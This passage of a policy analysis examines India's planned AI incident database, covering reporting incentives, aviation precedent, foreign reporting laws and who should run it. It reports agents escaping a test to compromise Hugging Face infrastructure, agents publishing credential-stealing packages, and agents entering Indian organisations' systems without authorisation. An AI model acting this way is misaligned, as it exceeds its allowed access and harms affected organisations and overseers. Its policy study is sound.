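In the private sector, the developer and the deployer usually know different things about an incident. A bank that buys a credit model sees which applicants it refused, while the vendor can see whether the same fault has appeared at other banks and which version introduced it. Both risk lawsuits, lost customers and a regulator's attention by reporting, and the vendor could lose several contracts at once. Each also has an incentive to wait for the other to report. Raju and Ravindran want contracts and user guidelines to settle in advance who is responsible for responding to an incident, which would at least remove unclear responsibility as an excuse for waiting.

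A company might still report to find out whether others have had the same problem, or to give its own account before a journalist does. The committee suggests several rewards for companies that adopt voluntary safeguards, such as government certification, technical help, and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new technology with some legal immunity. It does not say whether filing incident reports would earn any of them. Raju and Ravindran also mention credits for responsible practice. A reward for each report would favour companies with the most failures, so the government would do better to reward promptness and completeness.

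Researchers can test a system methodically and compare how it treats different groups of people. They seldom see what happens to real customers, so they would tend to report more hazards than incidents. Many would want to publish their findings first, because their careers depend on publishing. Their main risk is that a company accuses them of probing its system without permission. The confidentiality promised in the Guidelines is for organisations that report their own incidents, so it does little to protect researchers who report someone else's.

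Charities and legal aid groups hear from many people with the same problem, so they can spot patterns that individual victims mistake for bad luck. But some depend on good relations with the departments they would be reporting. They would also have to decide how much to reveal about clients who came to them in confidence.

Individuals know the most about the harm but often know the least about the technology. A woman whose ration card stops working may not know that software made the decision. She wants her rations restored, and a report to the database would not do that. Individuals also include employees, some of whom will know about faults that their employers have decided to hide and would risk their jobs by reporting them. The committee asks companies to protect people from retaliation when they use a company's own complaints system, but its passage on the incident database does not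 repeat this request, although employees would need the protection most there.

Sector regulators receive complaints and reports from a whole industry. A regulator might withhold information that companies gave it in confidence, or repeated failures that reflect badly on its own supervision. It would have a good reason to take part if the database warned it about faults that had already appeared in other industries.

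Regulators could also make reporting compulsory in their own sectors, even if reporting to the national database were voluntary. In October 2026 the telecoms regulator, TRAI, published a draft that would require telecom companies to report critical- and high-severity AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). If TRAI shared those reports, the national database would hold compulsory reports from telecom companies and voluntary ones from everybody else. Telecoms could then look like the most dangerous sector only because it reported the most incidents.

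### The protections in the Guidelines

MeitY's committee offers reporters three protections, each in a sentence or less: confidentiality, no threat of penalties, and separation from companies' complaints systems.

A warning is most useful when it names the product, which confidentiality may prevent. If a hospital reports that a scanning tool misses tumours in patients with a certain implant, other hospitals need to know which tool and which version. But the vendor will want its name kept out, and the first hospital may fear that the vendor will guess who complained. California's law on AI incidents illustrates the problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that Californian officials may share reports with other parts of government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure, and that the public gets only an annual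 summary. Raju and Ravindran want the database to anonymise incident data and give different users different levels of access. This could work if a product's other customers are among the users who can see its name.

The promise about penalties is harder to interpret. In its weakest form, it would mean only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission takes this position on serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A regulator can still investigate and punish what happened. A stronger version would stop regulators from using the report as evidence but let them gather their own. The strongest would be a "safe harbor" that shields whoever reports from sanctions. LawAI discusses this as an option for Europe, along with a milder version in which the regulator treats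 companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

The committee probably did not intend a complete safe harbour, because it wants regulators to enforce existing laws when an AI system breaks them. It cites a Reserve Bank of India committee that recommended a "tolerant" attitude towards first-time or one-off AI errors in finance, but it leaves enforcement strategy to each sector regulator. If a company's lawyer can't tell how much protection reporting would give, the lawyer will usually advise against it.

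The committee does not explain why complaints should be separate from the database, but there are good reasons. Someone handling a complaint has to identify the people involved, hear both sides and order a remedy. An analyst looking for patterns does not need to do any of this, and companies would be less open with an office that could also order them to pay compensation. However, the separation removes ordinary people's main reason for reporting, which is to get a remedy. Raju and Ravindran propose a two-level complaints process, first through the organisation and then through a national body, with independent reviews and appeals. If both levels sent the database an anonymised summary of each AI complaint, victims could pursue a remedy and analysts would still learn about the failure.

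### What aviation did

Aviation did much to establish the idea that people report more when they don't fear punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about the danger, but TWA's pilots received no warning.

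The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. This arrangement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), still exists.

In NASA's aviation reporting system, a pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something that went wrong, with contact details. NASA's analysts may phone to ask questions. They then remove the details that identify the person, send back a dated slip as proof of the report, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the account reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. Reports of accidents and crimes are not kept confidential,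 and NASA passes them to the authorities.

The FAA also gives pilots a personal reason to report quickly, even when they think nobody noticed the mistake. If the agency later discovers the violation by other means, it can still record the violation against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension under three conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years, and the report must have reached NASA within ten days.

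The system proposed by India's committee resembles ASRS in its aims but would lack several features that make ASRS work. The most important difference is who reports. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, and the report protects the pilot's own licence. Under the Guidelines, the typical reporter would be an organisation. Its engineers may want to report a fault, but its lawyers, sales staff or directors can stop the report. A closer equivalent would let individual engineers, doctors and officials report confidentially from inside their organisations. The Guidelines invite individuals to report but contain no plan for confidential reporting of this kind.

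The waiver would also do less to encourage reporting in AI than in aviation. A pilot fears suspension above all, which the FAA can waive. An Indian software vendor has no AI licence to lose. It fears lawsuits and losing customers, and a government promise of leniency would not protect it from either.

Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI incident reports than in aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so an unnamed report could be from any of them. But if only one company supplies face-matching software to a state's pension offices, readers could identify it from a report about that software even with its name removed.

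Finally, pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, because they were in the aircraft and their own safety was at risk. A company may use a biased hiring model for years without noticing the bias, and promising confidentiality won't lead it to report a problem it doesn't know about.

Aviation also has compulsory reporting, which people who cite ASRS as an argument for voluntary reporting tend to leave out. US airlines must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash or certain serious incidents. ASRS collects the smaller errors and near misses that people would be unlikely to report under a legal duty. If India followed this precedent, it would make reports of the worst AI incidents compulsory and keep the confidential channel for the rest.

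### The case for compulsion

Raju and Ravindran want a similar mixture, but with much heavier obligations. Developers and deployers of high-risk public systems would have to report, and so would organisations that use AI in their day-to-day operations. They also want a "legislative framework" requiring all AI providers to disclose the risks and incidents associated with any dataset, model or service they offer in India. Each stage, including reporting, verification and publication, would have a clear deadline.

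Citizens and other volunteers would also submit reports, and the automated search of news and court documents would be a useful check on both their reports and those from companies and departments. If newspapers in three states describe pensioners locked out by the same app and no department has reported it, the database's staff would know which departments to ask. The search would find very little about failures inside companies, because these seldom reach the press, so it couldn't replace the companies' own reports.

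The best argument for compulsory reporting is that a voluntary database is unfair to companies that check their models for problems. If two lenders' models both reject too many women, but only one lender checks, finds the bias and reports it, that lender will have an incident against its name while the other has a clean record. If customers or officials ever see the records, the lender that reported will learn not to do so again. Requiring both to report would remove some of this disadvantage, but only if they also had to look for problems, since otherwise the second lender could comply without ever checking.

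But the second group in the IIT Madras proposal is a serious weakness. "Organisations using AI in their day-to-day workflow" could soon describe most Indian businesses that use computers, including a travel agent that drafts emails with a chatbot. Raju and Ravindran do not limit the duty to serious incidents in that recommendation, and they define an incident broadly, so the travel agent could have to report every time the chatbot makes up a hotel. They also want regulators to be able to fine the responsible party or shut down its system, depending on how serious the incident is. A company that must report its own failure, and may be fined for it, will be guarded in how it describes what happened.

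### Reporting laws elsewhere

Other governments have imposed narrower reporting duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring or in deciding who gets public benefits. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

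The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the basic terms of the two American laws. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies, lists the deadlines under Article 73.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident", usually involving death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
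| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" with a likely causal link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Set by member states, within limits in the Act | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
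| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so providers will probably have little to report under it before those dates, and India cannot yet learn from European experience with it.

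Which incidents a government hears about depends more on what triggers a report than on the deadline or the fine. LawAI criticises SB 53's triggers. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A separate category for catastrophic risks requires harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that escapes from its test environment and attacks another company might meet none of these conditions. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend changes, including a new definition.

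In Europe the problem is that the definition of a serious incident is vague. The AI Act's definition is much the same as the OECD's, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms are undefined or unclear. LawAI describes two incidents from 2026. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public library of software for the programming language Ruby with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the May incident.

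The American laws would do little for most of the people India's database is meant to help. A face-matching app that stops pensions, for example, does not involve a frontier model or cause physical injury. Article 73 is a better fit because it covers public benefits and violations of rights. Its purposes are also similar to India's. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, along with a second aim of holding providers, and to some extent users, accountable.

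Article 73 also sensibly lets the provider send an incomplete report first and a full one later. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider must then investigate thoroughly, assess the risk and take corrective action. A rural pension office could send the initial report on the day of the failure, and its software vendor could do the rest.

### The burden on those who report

The committee argues that India should avoid "compliance-heavy" rules while its AI industry is young. Unlike a large bank, a start-up with six employees has no staff dedicated to filling in forms for regulators, so deciding whether an error counts as an incident takes time away from fixing it. The committee expects voluntary measures to produce the evidence for any binding rules that follow.

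Compulsion can also make reports worse. A company that can be fined for failing to report may report everything, burying the few serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. If it can also be fined for what a report contains, its lawyers may write one that meets the legal minimum and explains nothing. A badly designed law can produce both problems at once. SB 53 makes it easy to file a minimal report. LawAI notes that developers need give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

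These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty than against one covering every organisation that uses AI. New York exempts smaller developers by setting a revenue threshold, and a clear list of serious harms would settle most questions of definition for companies. India should be careful about copying the revenue threshold, because a tiny vendor may run the software that decides whether a million people receive food. The number of people who depend on a system would be a better test than the size of the company.

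The committee's timetable also deserves some scepticism, because it relies on voluntary reports to show whether compulsory reporting is necessary. The organisations that cause the most harm may be the ones that don't report, and a nearly empty database would then look like evidence that there is little harm. The government could avoid this mistake by checking voluntary reports against court cases, complaints and the press, much as Raju and Ravindran suggest.

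### The October 2026 disclosures

India had a test of voluntary reporting in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October CERT-In, the government's cyber incident agency, issued advisory CIAD-2026-0049, which it rated critical. Part of the advisory concerned AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several AI companies had told CERT-In that their agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations without authorisation. The agents had gone beyond their assigned research and evaluation work on the internet and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

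None of the affected organisations had noticed the problem. In every disclosed case, the AI company found it in an internal review and came forward, as CERT-In's *Advisories* and Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) report. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, which understates the number.

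This is good evidence for the committee's approach. The companies disclosed embarrassing failures to a foreign or domestic agency, apparently without any legal duty to do so, and India learned of intrusions it would otherwise have missed. It is also evidence against relying on the organisations that suffer an incident to report it. They already have to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, but they could not report intrusions they had not noticed, so a stricter duty would not have helped here.

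CERT-In heard only from companies that checked their agents' activity, recognised the problem and chose to report it. Nobody knows how many companies failed to take one of those steps. The disclosures show that voluntary reporting can work, but not how often it does, and a voluntary national database would have the same limitation.

The companies may also have had temporary reasons to come forward. The Hugging Face breach had become public in the summer, and by September Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) was reporting a renewed debate about binding oversight in India. A company that expects regulation can benefit from looking open. LawAI warns that some providers will be less willing to report than others, and that competition could make a willing provider reluctant.

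A law like those abroad would probably not have forced the companies to tell India. The main triggers in SB 53 would not apply, because reading business records causes no deaths. Article 73 has yet to take practical effect, and a general-purpose agent is not automatically a high-risk system under it. Article 55 comes closest to applying, because the European Commission interprets "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. LawAI argues that this should cover a model that carries out an attack as well as one that suffers it. But the report would go to the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Act allows European regulators to share such information with American ones, and India could seek a similar arrangement.

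To cover the case, a reporting duty would have to fall on the developer, since only the developer had the records, and it would have to apply to any unauthorised access, whether or not harm followed. LawAI recommends much the same for California. It wants developers to report events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. It would also require them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't escape the duty by not looking. In India such a rule would apply to a fairly small number of well-funded companies, so the worry about small firms would hardly arise. The trigger is also clear enough to leave little room for defensive reporting.

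The rest of the advisory describes attacks that no reporting rule would uncover, in which criminals used freely available AI tools against Indian organisations for money. The criminals would not report themselves, the developer of an openly published tool usually can't see who is using it, and the victims could not detect the access on their own. CERT-In learned of such attacks through its forensic analysis and by searching for intruders. A national database could record these attacks only after someone had detected them.

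Attacks can also move faster than reporting deadlines. In one criminal campaign, AI tools cut the time from first intrusion to final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who had only partly repaired their systems suffered another, larger attack within days. California's usual 15-day deadline would be far too late to help them, and even New York's 72-hour deadline would fall after most of the damage. Reports on that schedule can still protect later victims if the agency that receives them quickly passes on a warning.

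The October case supports compulsory reporting by the developers of powerful AI agents, but gives very little support to a general duty on organisations that use AI. For welfare systems, the department using the AI is a good candidate for a legal duty. When an app rejects pensioners, the department sees them at its offices, while a developer in another city may know nothing about it. The department also has strong reasons to hide the harm, so the January 2025 subcommittee's plan to start with public bodies looks wiser than the purely voluntary scheme that replaced it.

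### What a new law could settle

The government may soon have an opportunity to reconsider. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that a consultation paper would appear within a month. On 23 October he repeated the call for an AI law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay.

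A law would matter even if reporting stayed voluntary. MeitY can promise that reports to its database will not lead to penalties, but that promise would not stop a sector regulator from using its own powers or a court from demanding a report as evidence. Parliament could bind both, for example by barring the use of a voluntary report against the organisation that filed it. It could also protect employees who report over their employer's objections.

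Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Applied to incident reporting, this would require a welfare department to disclose a wrongful refusal on the same terms as a private lender. Disclosure by the department is arguably more urgent, because a pensioner it wrongly refuses cannot apply elsewhere, as a bank's customer could.

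## Who would run the database and how far it has got

The database would need an operator to receive, check and store reports, whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory. The Guidelines outline how the database would be arranged but don't name an operator. By December 2026 the government had set up the main committees that the Guidelines called for, but there was no public sign of the database.

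### How a report would reach the national level

MeitY's committee wants a federated system. Sector regulators or other "authorised entities" would keep local databases in the standard schema, and a central system would query those databases and collect their data.

Suppose a hospital in Nagpur uses an AI tool to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. After a software update, the tool clears three patients who have the disease, and their treatment starts weeks late. The Guidelines give only the outline of what would happen next, but a report would probably travel like this:

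1. The hospital reports the failure to whichever body keeps the health sector's database.
2. That body stores the report in the standard format, with the tool's name, its version and the type of harm in the same fields that every other sector uses.
3. An analyst at the national level wants to know whether the tool has failed elsewhere, so the central system sends one query to all the local databases.
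4. The health database returns the Nagpur record. The insurance regulator's database returns a second one, from an insurer that used the same tool to screen applicants.
5. The analyst sees that both failures followed the same update and tells policymakers, who can warn other users of the tool.

Even the first step is uncertain. The Guidelines list two health bodies, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the National Health Authority, alongside the sector regulators, but do not say which of them would take reports from hospitals. Raju and Ravindran note that some sectors in India have no regulator. For those sectors, they propose involving the relevant government department, after working out whether the matter belongs to a state or to the national government.

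The phrase "query and collect" also leaves it unclear how much the central system would hold. If the system copies every record, analysts can reread old reports when they notice a new pattern, but a single break-in could expose incident records from the whole country. If it only sends queries, each regulator keeps its own records and decides what to release. As a compromise, a central index could list each incident's product, version, date and type of harm, while the regulator keeps the full report.

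The main advantage of federation is that a banking regulator would understand a failed credit model better than a general office would. The main weakness is that a regulator might never build its database, leaving searches with no results from that sector. Telecoms is the furthest ahead because it already has an official format for records. The government is planning a database of AI failures in critical infrastructure, which Digital Watch describes as centralised. It could become the first local database if its designers make it compatible with the national system.

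Raju and Ravindran would divide the system by region as well as by sector. In their example, an application serves ten regions but only four or five report incidents, so the data misrepresents the harm. Regional databases would make such gaps easier to see, but they would also produce more duplicates. The Nagpur failure, for instance, could appear in both a Maharashtra database and a health database, and the central system would have to recognise the two records as one event to avoid counting it twice.

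### The classified layer

The committee also wants the databases to hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats", which are hostile campaigns that combine several such methods. Its only condition is that officials communicate and store the information securely. CERT-In's existing reporting channels would help monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. Law enforcement agencies could work with the AI Safety Institute and the expert committee on using incident reports to assess risks to telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

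At least part of the database would therefore be closed to the public, and the Guidelines include no commitment to open the rest. The classified records would also complicate the federated design. Most staff at sector regulators have no security clearance, so their searches would have to skip the classified records without revealing that those records exist. The simplest arrangement is probably two separate stores, with a small group of cleared analysts who can search both.

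Someone would also have to decide which store a case belongs in. If a foreign group clones a district official's voice to start a panic, the intelligence about the group may need protection, but thousands of people have already heard the recording. Officials could classify how they identified the group and still publish that the incident happened. Without such a rule, they could also classify cases that are merely embarrassing, such as a police face-matching system that keeps picking out the wrong people. Publishing the number of classified incidents each year, by sector and type of harm, would limit the damage to the public record.

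The intelligence role could also discourage ordinary organisations from reporting incidents. A hospital promised confidentiality will want to know whether the police can read its report. The committee mentions law enforcement only in connection with developing risk frameworks. That work may not require access to individual records, but the committee sets no limit on access.

### What the Guidelines leave open

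The table compares the Guidelines with the IIT Madras paper on five basic points. The white paper has little useful information on any of them.

| Question | Guidelines | IIT Madras paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | No operator named | An independent ombudsman, though other passages suggest other hosts |
| What is its legal basis? | None given | Existing laws, extended to cover AI harms, and new rules on disclosure |
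| Who pays? | No budget | No sum given; an advisory committee would allocate funds |
| Who checks reports? | No procedure | Full-time analysts, editors and managers |
| What does the public see? | No rule | Anonymised incidents and a quarterly summary |

The lack of a legal basis affects regulators as much as companies. The Reserve Bank and SEBI operate under their own statutes and have their own duties to the firms they supervise. MeitY's committee can recommend that they keep compatible databases, but it cannot require them to open their records to a central system. The Guidelines also do not specify what would happen to a regulator that ignored the schema.

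A budget matters because checking reports takes people. An office with no analysts could still collect reports through a web form, but it would soon have many unverified accusations that it could neither publish nor use.

### The ombudsman and the six stages

Raju and Ravindran propose that an independent ombudsman supervise the federated database, set procedures and audit the records. Only the analysts, editors and managers who handle incidents would work full time. The database engineers and communications staff would be part-time, which seems too little for a national system that has to stay secure and available. An advisory committee, also part-time, would oversee responses and might have the authority to shut down critical services, which would require people who are available at night.

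Their process has six stages. The Nagpur case shows how they fit together.

An incident is identified when somebody notices the failure or an automated search finds it. Raju and Ravindran recommend workshops to teach professionals and the public what an AI incident looks like, because many users do not know that AI is involved.

A hospital, for example, would file a report through a website or a messaging service such as WhatsApp, in a regional language if it prefers. Raju and Ravindran propose opening the system in phases, first to a closed community of developers, deployers and trusted organisations, then to mandatory reporters, voluntary reporters and finally citizens. They also suggest a pilot covering one or two uses of AI in one critical sector. For people without smartphones, they propose a toll-free voice line and local helpers.

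An analyst checks whether the report is true and whether the incident is ongoing, then classifies its risk, harm, severity and impact. An editor removes identifying details and standardises the language, and a managing editor approves the entry.

The entry is published in the database. The hospital receives an acknowledgement, and the organisation responsible and its regulator receive an incident note.

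To respond to an incident, the organisation responsible publishes an alert on its own website. It then sends the regulator and the database team a note on what it has done.

To resolve a case, the team reviews the response and updates the record. The team and the regulator together set the conditions for closing the case and for reopening it if the fault returns.

This is the only one of the Indian plans that follows a report through to a remedy, and it would give the Nagpur hospital a reason to take part. But the system generates the incident note when it publishes the entry, so the company behind the X-ray tool may first hear of the failure after an analyst, an editor and a managing editor have all finished with it. Meanwhile the tool could be clearing more patients who have tuberculosis. For an ongoing incident, the analyst should contact the company and the hospital's regulator on the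 first day, before any editing. Early contact would also give the company a chance to correct mistakes in the entry before publication.

Raju and Ravindran want the public database entry to hide the name of the organisation responsible so that companies will be candid. But they also want that organisation to publish an alert about the same incident on its own website, so anyone who compares the two could identify it. The plan would be more consistent if it named products in serious cases and kept secret the names of those who report incidents.

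Raju and Ravindran acknowledge that verification is the most difficult stage in practice. They tested some harmful prompts on a model and found that the interface could hide the offending text while marking it as a policy violation. A member of the public who complained about such an exchange would have little evidence of it. The database team has no access to the model's logs, so it would have to ask the deployer for them. Under a voluntary system the deployer could refuse, leaving the analyst with an unconfirmed report.

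The plan also has no deadlines yet. The reporter would receive an acknowledgement within "N" days, and the organisation responsible would publish its alert within "M" days and send its response within "M+K". Raju and Ravindran want the timing to depend on the severity of the case. They want a rapid response to cases like the nH Predict insurance denials, but accept gradual changes to YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which researchers found was amplifying harmful videos. Tying the timing to severity is sensible, but an analyst can't enforce the deadlines until the plan specifies the number of days.

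### Which institution should run it

CERT-In could probably start soonest. It has staff who handle incident reports every day, and AI companies turned to it when their agents entered Indian systems. Raju and Ravindran drew on its structure for their proposal. However, they argue that ordinary IT incident procedures are designed for systems that have either failed or not, and that technical staff can restore. A lending model that rejects too many women may be running exactly as its engineers expect. An analyst needs to understand lending and discrimination to recognise the harm, and CERT-In is a cybersecurity agency. It would be better suited to its role in the federated design, which is to keep the local database for security breaches.

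The AI Safety Institute would have more relevant expertise if it develops as the Guidelines intend. The committee wants it to test systems, study risks and advise policymakers, while sector regulators keep the power to enforce the law. Companies might speak more freely to a body that cannot fine them. But the ten functions the committee suggests for the institute do not include running an incident database. The institute's structure could also create conflicts of interest. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), private companies can join as partners and take on projects, so the institute could hold reports about its own partners' products.

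The January 2025 subcommittee wanted to put the database in a secretariat at MeitY, which has money and authority. But MeitY is also responsible for promoting AI. According to the Guidelines, its IndiaAI Mission is supporting four start-ups that are building Indian models, with 60% of the funding provided as equity. If MeitY ran the database and one of those models harmed people, any report of the harm would go to a ministry with a stake in the model's success. The ministry might handle the report well, but critics would have good reason to doubt that it had.

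An ombudsman avoids this conflict only if the office is really independent, and Raju and Ravindran are inconsistent about this. They suggest the AI Safety Institute as the governing body in one passage, but elsewhere place the incident management board under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar of MeitY's IndiaAI Mission. Real independence would require the law to protect the ombudsman's appointment and budget.

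The long-term plan is also risky. Following expert advice, the proposal would limit the database at first to collecting incidents, then let its operator become a monitor and eventually a "controller/regulator". A company deciding whether to report an incident in the first year would know that the operator might later have the power to punish it. NASA's aviation reporting system has kept pilots' trust partly because NASA never had that power.

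On balance, an independent office with its own statute looks like the best choice to run the database. It would have no power to punish, and CERT-In and the sector regulators would keep local databases. Passing a statute will take time, so a separate unit in the AI Safety Institute could reasonably host the database until then, if the institute can spare staff who do not also work on projects with companies.

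### The new committees

The government has acted on the committee's main institutional recommendation, with changes. In February 2026, a background paper from PIB, the government's press office, still used the name "AI Governance Group". By mid-April, MeitY had set up the group as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* calls India's "central institutional mechanism" for AI governance policy. Construction World's *Government Constitutes AI Governance And Economic Group* confirms that this formally puts the Guidelines' recommendation into effect.

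The group's membership is quite different from what the committee suggested. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, although the Guidelines had given the chair to the PSA, whose office recommended the database in its January 2026 white paper. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the PSA as an ordinary member with one of the ten seats. The list also includes the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the top civil servants for telecoms, economic affairs, and science and technology, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The home and foreign ministries, which the committee had suggested, are not on it.

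The group also has no sector regulators, although the committee had suggested including TRAI, the Reserve Bank, SEBI, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board, among others. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that their exclusion has raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement is. The omission is serious for the database because these regulators would keep the local records. The group could still consult them, but if it doesn't, it could approve a schema that the Reserve Bank finds unusable.

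Beyond safety, the group's mandate is to coordinate policy, assess the effects of AI on jobs, draw up a ten-year roadmap and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to IAPP. A record of failures would help it decide which uses to defer, so it has a practical reason to want the database. But its early attention seems to have gone elsewhere. In late April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group was set to argue for a unified legal framework covering AI companies, including chatbot developers.

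The Technology and Policy Expert Committee kept its name. Tech Observer dates its announcement to 13 April, and News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported it on 18 April. NeGD's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes the committee as a permanent advisory body. Its members include professors from IIT Madras and IIT Gandhinagar and people from industry.

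MeitY's most senior civil servant chairs the expert committee, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory support*. The same official also sits on the AIGEG, the group the committee advises, as its convener. The minister chairs the AIGEG, so MeitY leads both bodies. This should make decisions faster, but it also strengthens the case for putting the database outside MeitY, since an operator inside the ministry would have no outside body above it.

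### Whether the AI Safety Institute is working

Official and unofficial accounts of the institute's progress are hard to reconcile. The government announced it in January 2025. IndiaAI wrote then that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate it on a "hub and spoke" model, with universities and companies joining a central hub. In October 2025 Raju and Ravindran referred to "ongoing initiatives to create" an institute. A month later the Guidelines called it "recently established", and MeitY's most senior civil servant wrote in the foreword that the Mission had already set it up. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) said it was working to build AI safety and trust, with tools and frameworks under development.

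On 1 October 2026, the *Hindustan Times* published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. It defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them.

Both sides may be right, because they seem to mean different things by "institute". The government describes a network of partners with research projects, which appears to be active. The opinion piece calls for an organisation that tests models itself, perhaps like Britain's. India's testing capacity is unclear, since one headline is weak evidence that it has none and the official descriptions are weak evidence that it has much.

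A network can commission a taxonomy or a tool for detecting bias, but it is much less suited to running the database, because answering a hospital's report on a Sunday takes permanent staff, secure computers and someone in charge. The Guidelines recommend "adequate resources" for the institute and a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training. Until there is evidence of both, it would be unwise to assume that the institute could also take on the database.

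### Progress towards the database

The action plan in the Guidelines calls for groundwork for the database in the short term and its operation in the medium term. The groundwork is meant to produce "infrastructure in place for incident reporting". The committee did not say how long either term lasts. It suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule for other accountability measures, such as transparency reports and self-certification, and mentioned a period of 9 to 12 months, but it set no such period for the database.

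A news search and a web search on 6 December 2026 found no evidence that the national database was running. Neither search covered government tenders, parliamentary answers or committee reports, so preparatory work may be under way out of public view. CeRAI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, an undated newsletter from the IIT Madras centre, mentions the database only as a committee's recommendation.

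| Item in the action plan | Planned for | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Short term | Working under the name AIGEG, with a different chair and no sector regulators |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Short term | In place since April 2026 |
| Groundwork for the database | Short term | A telecom standard for incident records; no announced operator or budget |
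| National database in operation | Medium term | No sign that it is running |
| Amendments to the law | Medium term | Consultation paper overdue |

Thirteen months after the Guidelines appeared, the database can't yet be called late, because no deadline was ever set. But the government set up two committees in about five months, so the lack of a named operator probably reflects its priorities more than administrative difficulty. Naming one would take little effort and would give regulators somebody to agree a schema with.

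The delayed consultation paper on AI regulation is the most obvious place to settle the matter. When Vaishnaw announced it in October, he said it would focus on safety and named deepfakes as a particular concern, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. New capabilities are a fair reason to rewrite a paper on regulating the most advanced models, but not to put off deciding who should answer the hospital in Nagpur, because its X-ray tool can miss a case of tuberculosis without them.

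## Incident reports that Indian organisations already owe

Indian organisations already have to report some AI failures to the government, under rules meant mainly for cyberattacks, leaks of personal data and faulty medical devices. These rules cover security breaches well, misuse in part, and safety failures in only a few settings. None requires anyone to report a biased decision.

### Cyber incidents

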